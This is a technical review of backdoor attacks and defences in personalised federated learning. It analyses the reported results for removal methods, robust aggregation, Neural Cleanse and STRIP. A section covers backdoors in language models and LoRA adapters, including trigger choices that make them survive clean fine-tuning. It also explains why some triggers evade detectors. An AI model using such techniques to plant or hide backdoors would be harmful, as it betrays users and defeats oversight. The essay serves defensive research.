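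The learning rate matters less than it first seems to. Multiplying it by the number of steps gives a rough measure of how far training can move a model. With batches of 32, Qin and colleagues' clients take about 780 steps in 50 passes over 500 images, which gives $780 \times 0.01 = 7.8$. For Fan and colleagues, the figure is $45 \times 0.1 = 4.5$ if they kept their usual rate of 0.1. By this measure, Qin and colleagues' clients trained more and still lost none of the backdoor. But large steps can have effects that many small ones do not, so the rate may explain part of the difference.

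The starting model is a more likely cause. Under FedAvg, compromised clients train every part of the global model, so a client that fine-tunes it starts with a complete backdoor. Under FedBN, private normalisation layers weaken the response to the patch before fine-tuning starts. Suppose a patched image of a car scores higher for "bird" than for "car", by 3.5 in the global model but by only 0.3 in a FedBN client's model. If fine-tuning reduces both leads by 1, the global model still predicts "bird", but the FedBN client's model predicts "car" again.

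While federated training continues, a FedBN client receives a fresh copy of the backdoored shared parameters each time it takes part. After federated training ends, any part of the backdoor that the client's own clean training removes stays removed.

Fine-tuning FedAvg and FedBN models in the same experiment, with the same trigger and learning rate, would test this explanation, but neither group did this. For now, the results suggest that fine-tuning can remove a patch backdoor that personalisation has already weakened, but that a client shouldn't rely on it to clean a global model.

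### Resetting the classifier

Qin and colleagues' own remedy, Simple-Tuning, replaces the final classifier with random values and trains it on the client's clean data for ten passes. The rest of the network stays fixed. To see whether the reset mattered, they also retrained the existing classifier without it. These are their results for global models trained with FedAvg:

| Network and trigger | Before | Retrained without a reset | Simple-Tuning |
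|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, patch | 89.2% | 90.1% | 39.3% |
| ResNet-18, Blended | 97.5% | 97.4% | 47.2% |
| Small network, patch | 76.5% | 71.0% | 6.4% |
| Small network, Blended | 76.7% | 77.1% | 13.8% |

Results for Ditto were similar. Without the reset, retraining had almost no effect, as expected from the earlier three-number example. Resetting the classifier discards the weight that connects the patch to the target class. With the reset, the FedAvg clients' accuracy on clean images rose from about 78% to 81% on ResNet-18 and from about 74% to 76% on the small network.

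On ResNet-18, though, the trigger still produced the target class in 39% to 47% of cases. The new classifiers had seen only clean images, so part of the backdoor must have been in the extractor, which gave many triggered images features that resemble those of the target class. Perhaps a deeper network can hold more of the backdoor in its extractor, but Qin and colleagues compared only two networks, which also differ in other ways.

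FedRep protected ResNet-18 better than this, with an ASR below 20% for both triggers, even though its classifiers also train on clean data using a shared extractor. The likely reason is that all clients share a classifier under FedAvg, so the attacker's extractor learns features that match the target class for all clients, not just the attacker. Keeping the classifier private from the start therefore seems safer than resetting it at the end.

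ASR may also overstate how well the reset repairs a model. In the three-number example, clean training can't correct the weight for the patch, whether that weight came from the attacker or from a random reset. If the extractor responds strongly to the patch, a new random weight could push patched images towards an arbitrary class that differs between clients. That would lower the ASR without restoring correct predictions. Qin and colleagues don't report accuracy on triggered images, which could rule this out.

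### Methods designed to remove backdoors

Fan and colleagues also tested three established removal methods. Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) fine-tunes a copy of the model on clean data, then trains the original so that its internal signals are strongest in the same places as the copy's. I-BAU, which *DCInject* also used, reduces the model's oversensitivity to input changes. BAERASER tries to reconstruct the trigger from the model, then trains the model to remove the trigger's effect.

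The table below shows attack success rates under FedRep on CIFAR-10, with dashes where no figure has been published. It adds Perdoor and Iba, which compute a separate trigger for each image. Perdoor does this with repeated gradient steps and Iba with a generator.

| Attack | Before | NAD | I-BAU | Simple-Tuning | BAERASER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurotoxin | 28.4% | 25.9% | 12.4% | 19.8% | 13.1% |
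| LF-Attack | 12.8% | 11.9% | 11.5% | 12.6% | 15.2% |
| BapFL | – | – | – | 22.8% | 17.6% |
| PFedBA | – | – | – | 42.4% | 31.9% |
| Iba | – | – | – | 49.3% | 79.0% |
| Perdoor | – | – | – | 63.2% | 84.1% |
| Bad-PFL | 98.0% | 86.3% | 76.6% | 88.8% | 91.5% |

Under FedBN, Bad-PFL's attack success rate was still 76.2% after the NAD defence and 75.2% after I-BAU. The corresponding rates were 52.4% and 50.5% for Neurotoxin, and 39.8% and 25.8% for LF-Attack. No defence brought Bad-PFL below 75%.

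The attacks differ most clearly under BAERASER, which left the ASR at 79% or more for the three attacks that compute a new trigger for each image and below 32% for all the others. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of reconstructing a trigger that changes from image to image. A single recovered pattern can approximate PFedBA's patch, which is the same in every image, but not a generator's varying output. On this evidence, varying the trigger helps an attack survive BAERASER, whether or not the trigger consists of the target class's natural features.

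It is harder to tell how much of PFedBA's backdoor the methods removed, because Fan and colleagues give no ASR for it without a defence. In its own paper, PFedBA reached an ASR of 99.4% under FedRep. If it did about as well in Fan and colleagues' tests, both methods removed more than half of the effect. BapFL's figures also lack a baseline, and Ye and colleagues' test of BapFL against Simple-Tuning can't supply one because it used handwritten digits.

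Simple-Tuning is also a weak test under FedRep. Honest FedRep clients already have classifiers that they trained on clean data and never shared, so resetting and retraining one should change little. The nine points that Bad-PFL lost may come from details of the retraining, such as its length.

NAD and I-BAU did little against the patches under FedBN. Neurotoxin kept an ASR above 50% after either method, whereas 45 steps of plain fine-tuning reduced it to 18.4%. NAD also lowered clean accuracy by about five points. Fan and colleagues do not list their settings for these two methods, and settings can greatly affect the results. In the *DCInject* experiments, I-BAU removed a plain patch backdoor almost completely on a similar network. The weak results against patches may therefore be due more to how Fan and colleagues ran the methods than to how durable the patches are.

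With Bad-PFL the order was reversed, and I-BAU worked better than fine-tuning. Under FedRep, I-BAU lowered the attack's ASR by 21 points, while 45 steps of fine-tuning lowered it by one. Ordinary clean training teaches a model to keep using bird features, while I-BAU makes it less sensitive to small changes in the input. This result gives some support to treating Bad-PFL's trigger as an adversarial perturbation, and suggests that a stronger version of I-BAU's training might lower the ASR further.

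### Language models and adapters

Most of this evidence comes from small image classifiers. Wang and colleagues also tested EDBA on transformers that classify reviews, using film reviews from IMDB and business reviews from Yelp. Their text trigger consists of rare words that replace some of the words in a review. To choose the positions, they replace the word at each position $i$ in turn and measure how much the model's prediction changes:

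$$S_i = 1 - \cos\big(F(X),\, F(X_{\setminus i})\big)$$

$F(X)$ is the prediction for the original text and $F(X_{\setminus i})$ the prediction after the replacement. The trigger words go where $S_i$ is highest.

In one test on Yelp reviews with IID data, a compromised client took part in every tenth round for the first 100 rounds. The attack success rate (ASR) reached nearly 100% after a few poisoned updates and stayed there after the client left. The researchers picked the trigger's rare words by hand, so the result doesn't show that maximising the distinction between tasks made the backdoor last.

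A simpler explanation is that a language model has separate parameters for each word or word fragment, and training changes them only when that word or fragment appears. If no honest client's reviews contain the rare words, the parameters for those words should stay almost exactly as the attacker left them. A patch on an image lacks this protection because the network processes it with the same filters as the rest of the picture. Clean training still changes the rest of a language model, so this can only be part of the reason.

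*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies larger models outside federated learning. The attacker plants a backdoor in a language model before publishing it, and users then fine-tune the model on clean data. The attack, P-Trojan, chooses trigger words so that the backdoor's gradient points in a similar direction to the ordinary task's. PFedBA does much the same with the colours of a patch.

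After clean fine-tuning on the same sentiment task, a trigger without this optimisation fell from an ASR of 100% to 70%, while P-Trojan's stayed at 100%. The cosine similarity between the two gradients was 0.20 for the ordinary trigger and 0.60 for P-Trojan's. Cui and colleagues also derive a limit on how much fine-tuning can harm the backdoor. If $L_b$ is the backdoor's loss, $\Delta$ the largest change that fine-tuning makes to the parameters and $c$ the cosine similarity, then

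$$L_b(\theta+\delta\theta) \;\le\; L_b(\theta) + \frac{\beta}{2}\Delta^2 - \upsilon\,\Delta\, G\, c$$

where $\beta$, $\upsilon$ and $G$ are positive constants. The right-hand side is no higher than the original loss as long as $\Delta \le 2\upsilon G c/\beta$. Raising $c$ from 0.20 to 0.60 therefore triples the amount of fine-tuning that the guarantee covers. It also requires the model to stay at least as good at the attacker's chosen task, so users who take care to preserve that skill help to preserve the backdoor. Cui and colleagues indeed conclude that fine-tuning methods designed to prevent forgetting make backdoors more persistent.

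Their explanation of the ordinary trigger's decline is less complete. They say clean training works against this trigger because its similarity is low. But a similarity of 0.20 is still positive, so a small step along the clean gradient should help the backdoor slightly. They measure similarity at the output of the model's last layer and choose the trigger before poisoning the model, so the number doesn't describe how the gradients relate later, when users are fine-tuning all the parameters.

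Many people now customise language models with adapters instead of retraining the whole model. The most common kind, LoRA, keeps the original parameters fixed and adds the product of two narrow matrices to each large weight matrix. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, a rank-8 adapter has 16,000 trainable parameters instead of a million. In a federated system, clients could exchange only these adapters, which would be a form of partial model-sharing. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) shows that poisoned training data can reliably backdoor an adapter, again outside federated learning. It examines how little poisoned data is enough, how much results vary between runs, whether similar triggers also work and how easily a defender can detect the attack. Whether such a backdoor survives when a user trains the adapter further on clean data is a separate question, and the most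 important one for personalised language models.

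## Can the server or the clients detect these attacks?

A defender can look for a backdoor in the updates clients send to the server, in a client's finished model, or in the inputs the model receives in use. The server receives the updates but not the parameters clients keep private, while each client has its whole model but not the other clients' updates.

### How a server can limit unusual updates

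Robust aggregation replaces the plain average with a rule that limits the influence of updates that look abnormal. Fan and colleagues tested four such rules. To see how they differ, suppose five clients want to raise one parameter by 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 4.0 and 1.5 hundredths. The 4.0 comes from an honest client, the only one with many pictures of frogs, and the 1.5 comes from the attacker.

| Rule | What the server does | Change, in hundredths |
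|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | Averages all five | 1.72 |
| Clipping at 2 | Shortens 4.0 to 2.0, then averages | 1.32 |
| Multi-Krum, keeping four | Drops 4.0, then averages the rest | 1.15 |
| Median | Takes the middle value | 1.2 |
| Sign, with a step of 1 | Keeps only the direction of the average | 1 |

A real update $u$ is a long list of changes, one for each parameter. Clipping usually limits the length of the whole list to a threshold $c$:

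$$u \cdot \min\!\left(1,\; \frac{c}{\lVert u\rVert}\right)$$

Multi-Krum scores each update by summing its squared distances to its nearest neighbours, then averages the updates with the lowest scores. With two neighbours, the frog photographer's update scores 14.09 and the attacker's scores 0.34. The median rule takes the middle value for each parameter separately. Sign aggregation moves every parameter up or down by the same fixed amount.

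All four rules reduce the honest frog photographer's influence, and none singles out the attacker. If the clients had similar images, the honest changes might all lie between 0.9 and 1.2, and a change of 1.5 would stand out. With non-IID data, honest updates can differ more from one another than a careful attacker's update differs from most of them. If the server discards unusual updates, it also loses what it could have learned about frogs.

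Qin and colleagues met this trade-off when they defended plain FedAvg against the Blended trigger on non-IID data. Clipping at 1 gave no protection, while clipping at 0.5 lowered the ASR but also significantly reduced clean accuracy. Adding random noise to the updates had the same drawback, as did Krum, which keeps only the most typical update. Multi-Krum, which kept seven of ten updates, preserved more accuracy but did not stop the attack.

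### What the four rules do to Bad-PFL

Fan and colleagues applied the rules to FedBN and FedRep on CIFAR-10. The first six rows of the table give ASRs for some of their attacks, and the last two give clean accuracy.

| | No defence | Clipping | Multi-Krum | Median | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurotoxin, FedBN | 59.5% | 54.9% | 39.0% | 53.8% | 20.0% |
| PGD-Bkd, FedBN | 54.8% | 94.3% | 73.5% | 64.0% | 14.9% |
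| DBA, FedBN | 31.3% | 30.9% | 28.4% | 30.6% | 12.2% |
| Bad-PFL, FedBN | 82.2% | 82.7% | 80.3% | 50.5% | 24.1% |
| Neurotoxin, FedRep | 28.4% | 20.4% | 27.2% | 23.4% | 19.2% |
| Bad-PFL, FedRep | 98.0% | 97.3% | 96.2% | 77.2% | 20.3% |
| Clean accuracy under Bad-PFL, FedBN | 80.7% | 82.6% | 66.9% | 74.4% | 31.4% |
| Clean accuracy under Bad-PFL, FedRep | 80.3% | 81.6% | 70.4% | 70.2% | 34.5% |

Only sign aggregation reduced Bad-PFL's attack success rate (ASR) to below 50%, but the resulting models classified only about a third of clean images correctly. Every parameter moves by 0.01 in every round, even if the clients' updates would change it by only 0.001, so the model can't converge. A smaller step might help, but Fan and colleagues report results for only one step size. The low ASR is weak evidence that sign aggregation removes the attack, because a model that has hardly learned to recognise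 birds can't respond reliably to bird features either.

Another weakness of the rule is that the server takes the sign after averaging. If nine clients want to lower a parameter by 0.01 and the attacker submits an increase of 0.1, the average is +0.001 and the parameter goes up. A majority vote on the direction would have lowered it by nine votes to one.

Fan and colleagues rate the median as the best of the four and write that it mitigates most of the attacks, but this overstates its effect. The patches were already weak under FedRep without it. Under FedBN, it lowered LF-Attack's ASR by 15 points, Neurotoxin's by only six and DBA's by less than one, while PGD-Bkd's rose. Bad-PFL's ASR fell the most, by 32 points, and ended below those of Neurotoxin and PGD-Bkd.

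That drop in ASR under the median bears on whether Bad-PFL is a backdoor. If honest clients' data alone taught the models to respond to the trigger, reducing the attacker's influence on the global model should make little difference. Lower clean accuracy is not enough to explain the drop, since Multi-Krum reduced FedBN's clean accuracy more than the median did and left the ASR at 80%. The result therefore suggests that the poisoned updates contribute to the attack's success. This evidence is indirect, though, because the median also changes what the model learns from honest clients, and perturbations may transfer less well to the resulting models.

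### Why a defence can help PGD-Bkd

Clipping raised PGD-Bkd's ASR under FedBN from 55% to 94%, probably because it shortened honest updates but not the attacker's. Fan and colleagues set the clipping threshold to 1, the same as PGD-Bkd's own limit. Suppose nine honest updates each have a length of 5 and the attacker's has a length of 1. Clipping shortens the honest updates to 1, which raises the attacker's share of the total length from 1/46, or about 2%, to 10%.

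The explanation depends on how Fan and colleagues applied clipping. Their appendix describes limiting the size of "each parameter", not the length of the whole update. Few parameters in a network exceed 1, so that limit would seldom apply and could hardly have caused such a jump.

Multi-Krum and the median raised PGD-Bkd's ASR too, by 19 and 9 points respectively. A small update may pass these rules easily on non-IID data. If honest clients' updates change a parameter by +5, +4, −4 and −5, an attacker's change of +1 is closer to the middle than any of them. Under FedRep, none of the three rules helped the attack, presumably because the private classifiers still hindered it.

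### When Multi-Krum works

Multi-Krum did better in *Lurking in the shadows*, where it limited the fixed patch's ASR to 10.4% with fine-tuning and 25.5% with Ditto, while clean accuracy stayed near 90%. But CerP, which adjusts the patch slightly, still reached 80.8% and 83.6%. Without an attack, both ASRs were about 2%.

*You Can Backdoor Personalized Federated Learning* (2023) reports that BapFL got past Multi-Krum once the attackers limited the size of their changes. Multi-Krum catches attackers whose updates stand out, so attackers who know this can evade it by keeping their updates similar to the others.

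It is not entirely clear how Fan and colleagues ran Multi-Krum. They write that the server keeps the five clients with the "highest distance scores", whereas the usual rule keeps the lowest. This is probably a wording error, but if the code did the same, the server was choosing the most unusual updates. That might explain why, under FedBN, clean accuracy fell by 14 points while Bad-PFL's ASR fell by only two. They also configured the rule for one compromised client per round, although about a quarter of the rounds would have had two or more.

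### Measuring distance in three ways

The Multi-metrics Adaptive Defence (MAD), from *Multi-metrics adaptively identifies backdoors in Federated learning* (2023), compares updates by three measures at once. Manhattan distance adds up the differences between two updates, parameter by parameter. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between them, and cosine similarity compares only their directions.

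An update can look normal by one measure and odd by another. For example, an honest update of $(3, 4)$ and a poisoned one of $(5, 0)$ both have a Euclidean length of 5, so clipping scales them by the same factor. But their Manhattan lengths are 7 and 5, and their cosine similarity is 0.6, well below the value of 1 for updates in the same direction.

On CIFAR-10, the researchers tried every combination of the three measures against PGD-Bkd (called PGD there) and a version of it that uses edge-case images. These are the attack success rates in the global model:

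| Measures | PGD | Edge-case PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan | 25.6% | 64.8% |
| Euclidean | 17.8% | 54.1% |
| Cosine | 30.0% | 66.8% |
| Manhattan and Euclidean | 28.6% | 67.4% |
| Manhattan and cosine | 23.7% | 6.6% |
| Euclidean and cosine | 16.1% | 63.8% |
| All three | 0.6% | 3.1% |

Manhattan distance and cosine similarity together nearly stopped the edge-case attack but not the ordinary one, and no pair of measures stopped both attacks. Model replacement, which relies on scaled updates, was much easier to catch, and any single measure held its attack success rate (ASR) to about 2% or less. On CINIC-10, another image dataset, MAD cut the ASR from 36.2% to 4.6% but lowered clean accuracy by about four points.

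Fan and colleagues then tested MAD with personalised models under FedRep. Bad-PFL's ASR fell only from 98.0% to 90.7%, and clean accuracy fell from 80.3% to 74.4%. With MAD, PFedBA still had an ASR of 55.9%, Iba 55.6% and Perdoor 46.9%. Neurotoxin and LF-Attack fell to 19.5% and 10.5%, but both were already weak under FedRep.

The 90.7% has two possible explanations. Bad-PFL's poisoned updates may look ordinary enough for MAD to accept, which is plausible because a trigger that already works on the model needs little further training. Or MAD may reject many of them, and the trigger works anyway because it resembles an adversarial perturbation. In that case, the server would have detected the attackers without protecting the clients. Fan and colleagues report ASRs but not the share of compromised updates that the server rejected, which would distinguish the two explanations.

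### Searching a finished model for a small trigger

The server does not have FedRep clients' classifiers or Ditto clients' personalised models, so any search for backdoors in the models people actually use has to happen on the clients.

The best-known method for this is *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues. It checks how much images must be changed for the model to assign them all to a given class, and looks for a class that needs suspiciously little change. Without a backdoor, turning every image into a "bird" should take a large change, but a backdoor makes a small one enough to produce the target class.

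It first treats one class $y_t$ as a possible target and computes the smallest trigger that sends clean images there. As in PFedBA's formula, $m$ is the mask and $\Delta$ holds the colours, but the mask can now take any value from 0 to 1:

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\; \sum_x L\big(F(x\odot(1-m)+\Delta\odot m),\,y_t\big) + \lambda\,|m|$$

The first term is small when the model classifies the triggered images as $y_t$. The second is the sum of the mask's values, which for a solid patch is the number of pixels it covers. The method adjusts $\lambda$ during the search so that the trigger works on more than 99% of the images. It then repeats the search for every other class and compares the trigger sizes.

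The comparison uses an anomaly index. If $s$ is the size of a class's trigger, the index is

$$\frac{|s-\text{median size}|}{1.4826\times\text{median absolute deviation}}$$

where the median absolute deviation is the median of all the classes' distances from the median size. Suppose the ten classes need triggers of 15, 50, 55, 58, 60, 62, 64, 66, 70 and 75 pixels. The median is 61 and the median absolute deviation is 5.5, so the class with the 15-pixel trigger has an index of $46/(1.4826\times5.5)\approx5.6$. If that trigger covered 43 pixels instead, the index would be 2.2. A trigger of 79 pixels would also have an index of 2.2, but the method flags only classes whose triggers are unusually small.

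Wang and colleagues flag a class when its index is above 2. Their six backdoored models all scored above 3, and the matching clean models all scored below 2. The method also wrongly flagged some classes, including 23 of the 1,283 people in a face-recognition model.

### Is an index of 2.2 a warning?

Fan and colleagues applied Neural Cleanse to the FedRep models of ten honest clients. The target class had an average index of 5.8 after Neurotoxin, 5.7 after LF-Attack, 4.9 after PFedBA and 2.2 after Bad-PFL. Other classes averaged 1.9.

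Bad-PFL's average index of 2.2 over ten models is still above the usual threshold of 2, though several of the models could be below it. A client whose model had an index of 2.2 would flag the right class if the recovered trigger was unusually small. Fan and colleagues don't state whether it was unusually small or unusually large, and they compare the attacks with one another without applying the threshold.

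The figure of 1.9 for the other classes is harder to believe. By definition of the median absolute deviation, half of a model's ten classes have an index of at most $1/1.4826\approx0.67$, and a target class with an index of 2.2 or more is not among them. For the nine other classes to average 1.9, the four highest must average about 3.4. Even if Fan and colleagues left out the factor of 1.4826, those four would average about 3. Either several non-target classes in a typical model look abnormal, or 1.9 is not a plain average.

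Non-IID data could produce such odd classes without any attack. A client with many images of ships and one of a bird may have a classifier that readily predicts "ship" and almost never "bird", so the triggers for those two classes would differ greatly in size. A warning at 2.2 would then be of little use, because the client would get similar warnings about classes that aren't backdoor targets. Settling this would require running Neural Cleanse on unattacked FedRep models, and Fan and colleagues report no such results.

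Fan and colleagues also gave their clients more clean data than real ones would have. The search needs correctly labelled clean images, and the experiments used the CIFAR-10 test set, which has 1,000 images of each class. An honest client would have only a few hundred images of its own.

Neural Cleanse is poorly suited to Bad-PFL in any case, because it looks for triggers with a small mask total. A patch of three by three pixels has a total of 9. Changing all 1,024 pixels of a mid-grey image by three brightness steps out of 255 gives a total of about 24, even though nobody would see the difference. Neural Cleanse also searches for one pattern that works on every image, while Bad-PFL computes a new one for each. The method doesn't cover semantic triggers, because Wang and colleagues don't count unaltered images with wrong labels as backdoors.

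### Blending each input with other images

A client can also check each image as it arrives. Fan and colleagues tested *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019), a method that relies on the trigger patch overriding everything else in the picture. The client makes, say, 100 copies of the incoming image and blends each with a different clean image. The model should have low confidence in its prediction for a blend of a car and a frog. If the car image carries a working trigger, the model may still classify every blend as a bird with high confidence.

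For each blend the client computes the entropy of the model's prediction, a measure of its uncertainty, and then averages over the $N$ blends:

$$H = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big(-\sum_{i} y_{n,i}\log_2 y_{n,i}\Big)$$

Here $y_{n,i}$ is the probability the model gives to class $i$ for blend $n$. An even split between two classes has an entropy of 1, and a split of 99% to 1% has an entropy of 0.08. The client rejects the image if $H$ is below a cut-off. It can set this cut-off from clean images alone, by picking the value that would wrongly reject, for example, 1% of them.

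In one of Gao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, clean images had a mean score of 0.97 with a standard deviation of 0.30. The cut-off, set to reject 1% of clean images, was 0.28, and it caught every triggered image. The check is fast enough for many uses. On traffic signs, ten blends were enough, and they added about 6 milliseconds to a prediction that took 4.6 milliseconds.

STRIP detected faint triggers in Gao and colleagues' tests. When a Hello Kitty picture was laid over the whole image at 70% transparency, much like the Blended trigger, STRIP separated all the triggered images from the clean ones. It missed a smaller trigger at 90% transparency in only 0.1% of cases. It was weaker against triggers designed to work only on images from certain classes, which Gao and colleagues consider an open problem.

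Fan and colleagues measured average entropies of 0.13 for Neurotoxin, 0.12 for LF-Attack, 0.25 for PFedBA, 0.77 for Bad-PFL and 0.92 for clean images. They don't give a cut-off or say how many images a client would catch, but Gao and colleagues' spread allows an estimate. If clean entropies have a standard deviation of 0.30, the cut-off that rejects 1% of clean images is about $0.92-2.33\times0.30\approx0.22$. The two patch attacks, Neurotoxin and LF-Attack, fall below it on average, and PFedBA is just above. A client willing to reject 2% of clean images could raise the cut-off to 0.30, which would also catch the average PFedBA image.

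This test supports the claim that Bad-PFL is hard to detect. The average score of its images is only half a standard deviation below the clean average. To catch an image with that score, the client would need a cut-off of 0.77, which would also reject about 31% of clean images.

Blending probably disrupts Bad-PFL because the trigger depends on the image. The attacker computes the noise and the target component for one car. Giving each picture half the weight shrinks a change of eight steps to four, and the frog adds strong features that the attacker did not plan for. A fixed patch also fades, but the compromised clients have trained the model to respond to that exact pattern on any background. An ordinary adversarial perturbation also depends on the image and might well get past STRIP too, so the result is not evidence that Bad-PFL is hard to detect because of natural features.

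### How can a failed attack look so detectable?

Under FedRep, LF-Attack's ASR is 12.8%, barely above the 10% of a model with no backdoor. Yet LF-Attack has nearly the highest anomaly index and the lowest entropy of the four attacks.

| Attack | ASR under FedRep | Anomaly index | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurotoxin | 28.4% | 5.8 | 0.13 |
| LF-Attack | 12.8% | 5.7 | 0.12 |
| Bad-PFL | 98.0% | 2.2 | 0.77 |

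Suppose LF-Attack's patch fully controls the 13% of images that end up in the target class and has no effect on the rest. The average entropy would then be about $0.87\times0.92\approx0.80$. The same calculation gives 0.66 for Neurotoxin, and the reported values for both attacks are far lower.

The patch may control the predictions without producing the target class. The shared extractor responds strongly to it, and each honest client's private classifier may turn that response into a confident prediction of some other class. STRIP's formula would not reveal the difference, because it averages the entropy of separate predictions without measuring whether they agree. A model that assigns 99% probability to "ship" for one blend and 99% to "frog" for the next has the same low entropy as one that assigns 99% to "bird" every time.

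The high anomaly index is compatible with this, because Neural Cleanse computes its own trigger and may find one that works better than the attacker's. In two face-recognition models that Wang and colleagues examined, the recovered triggers were about six and eleven times smaller than the originals and appeared in a different part of the image. Neural Cleanse could likewise find a small pattern that uses the extractor's response to make a private classifier predict the target class, even though LF-Attack's own patch does not.

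It's also possible that the detection figures come from models on which LF-Attack worked. Its ASR was 95.9% under plain FedAvg, where an entropy of 0.12 would be unsurprising. But Fan and colleagues state that they used FedRep, so their paper would have to contain an error.

Publishing the same ten models' accuracy on patched images would help show whether their private classifiers ignore the patch. If the accuracy is close to the usual 80%, they do, and the detection figures need another explanation. If it is very low, FedRep stops the attacker from choosing the class but doesn't stop the patch from causing mistakes, so it protects against patches less well than the ASR suggests.

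### Defences built for personalised models

All the methods so far come from work on ordinary models or on federated learning with a single global model. In *PFL-ALP* (2025), the server groups similar updates into clusters that it revises during training, which should reduce the risk of treating an honest client with unusual data as an attacker. Each client then cleans its model using Neural Attention Distillation (NAD), the removal method Fan and colleagues tried on Bad-PFL, with added guidance from its personalised model.

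Across three datasets, with 30% to 90% malicious clients, PFL-ALP lowered the ASR by more than 69.4 percentage points and clean accuracy by less than 12.4 points. A 69.4-point drop would reduce an ASR of 98% to about 29%, or one of 80% to about 11%, so the figure alone isn't enough to show that the backdoor was gone. The largest accuracy losses could also cancel much of what a client gains from personalisation.

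The range of malicious clients is impressive, because rules such as the median stop working once most of the updates are poisoned. With 90% malicious clients, cleaning by the clients presumably provides most of the protection. That would be a concern with Bad-PFL, which ordinary NAD weakened only a little. The added guidance comes from a personalised model that has learned the target class's features from clean data, so there is no obvious reason for it to weaken a trigger made from those features.

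Zhang, Guo and Gong (2025), in *pFedSAM*, propose a defence based on personalised sharpness-aware minimisation. Standard sharpness-aware minimisation looks for parameters $\theta$ that keep the loss low even after the worst small change $\epsilon$ to them:

$$\min_\theta\; \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le\rho}\; L(\theta+\epsilon)$$

Suppose two sets of parameters both have a loss of 0.10, but a small change to the parameters raises the loss to 0.12 for the first set and 0.60 for the second. Ordinary training does not distinguish between them, while this method favours the first. The resulting model might be less affected by the parameter changes that a poisoned update brings. But Bad-PFL changes the input, and a model that is stable under small parameter changes can still be sensitive to input changes.

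A limited search found no defence from 2026 that its designers had tested on a natural-feature trigger such as Bad-PFL's. It did find new attacks, including *DCInject*. The defences against adversarial perturbations described earlier, by Fan and Chen and by Xiong and colleagues, may be the most relevant from 2026.
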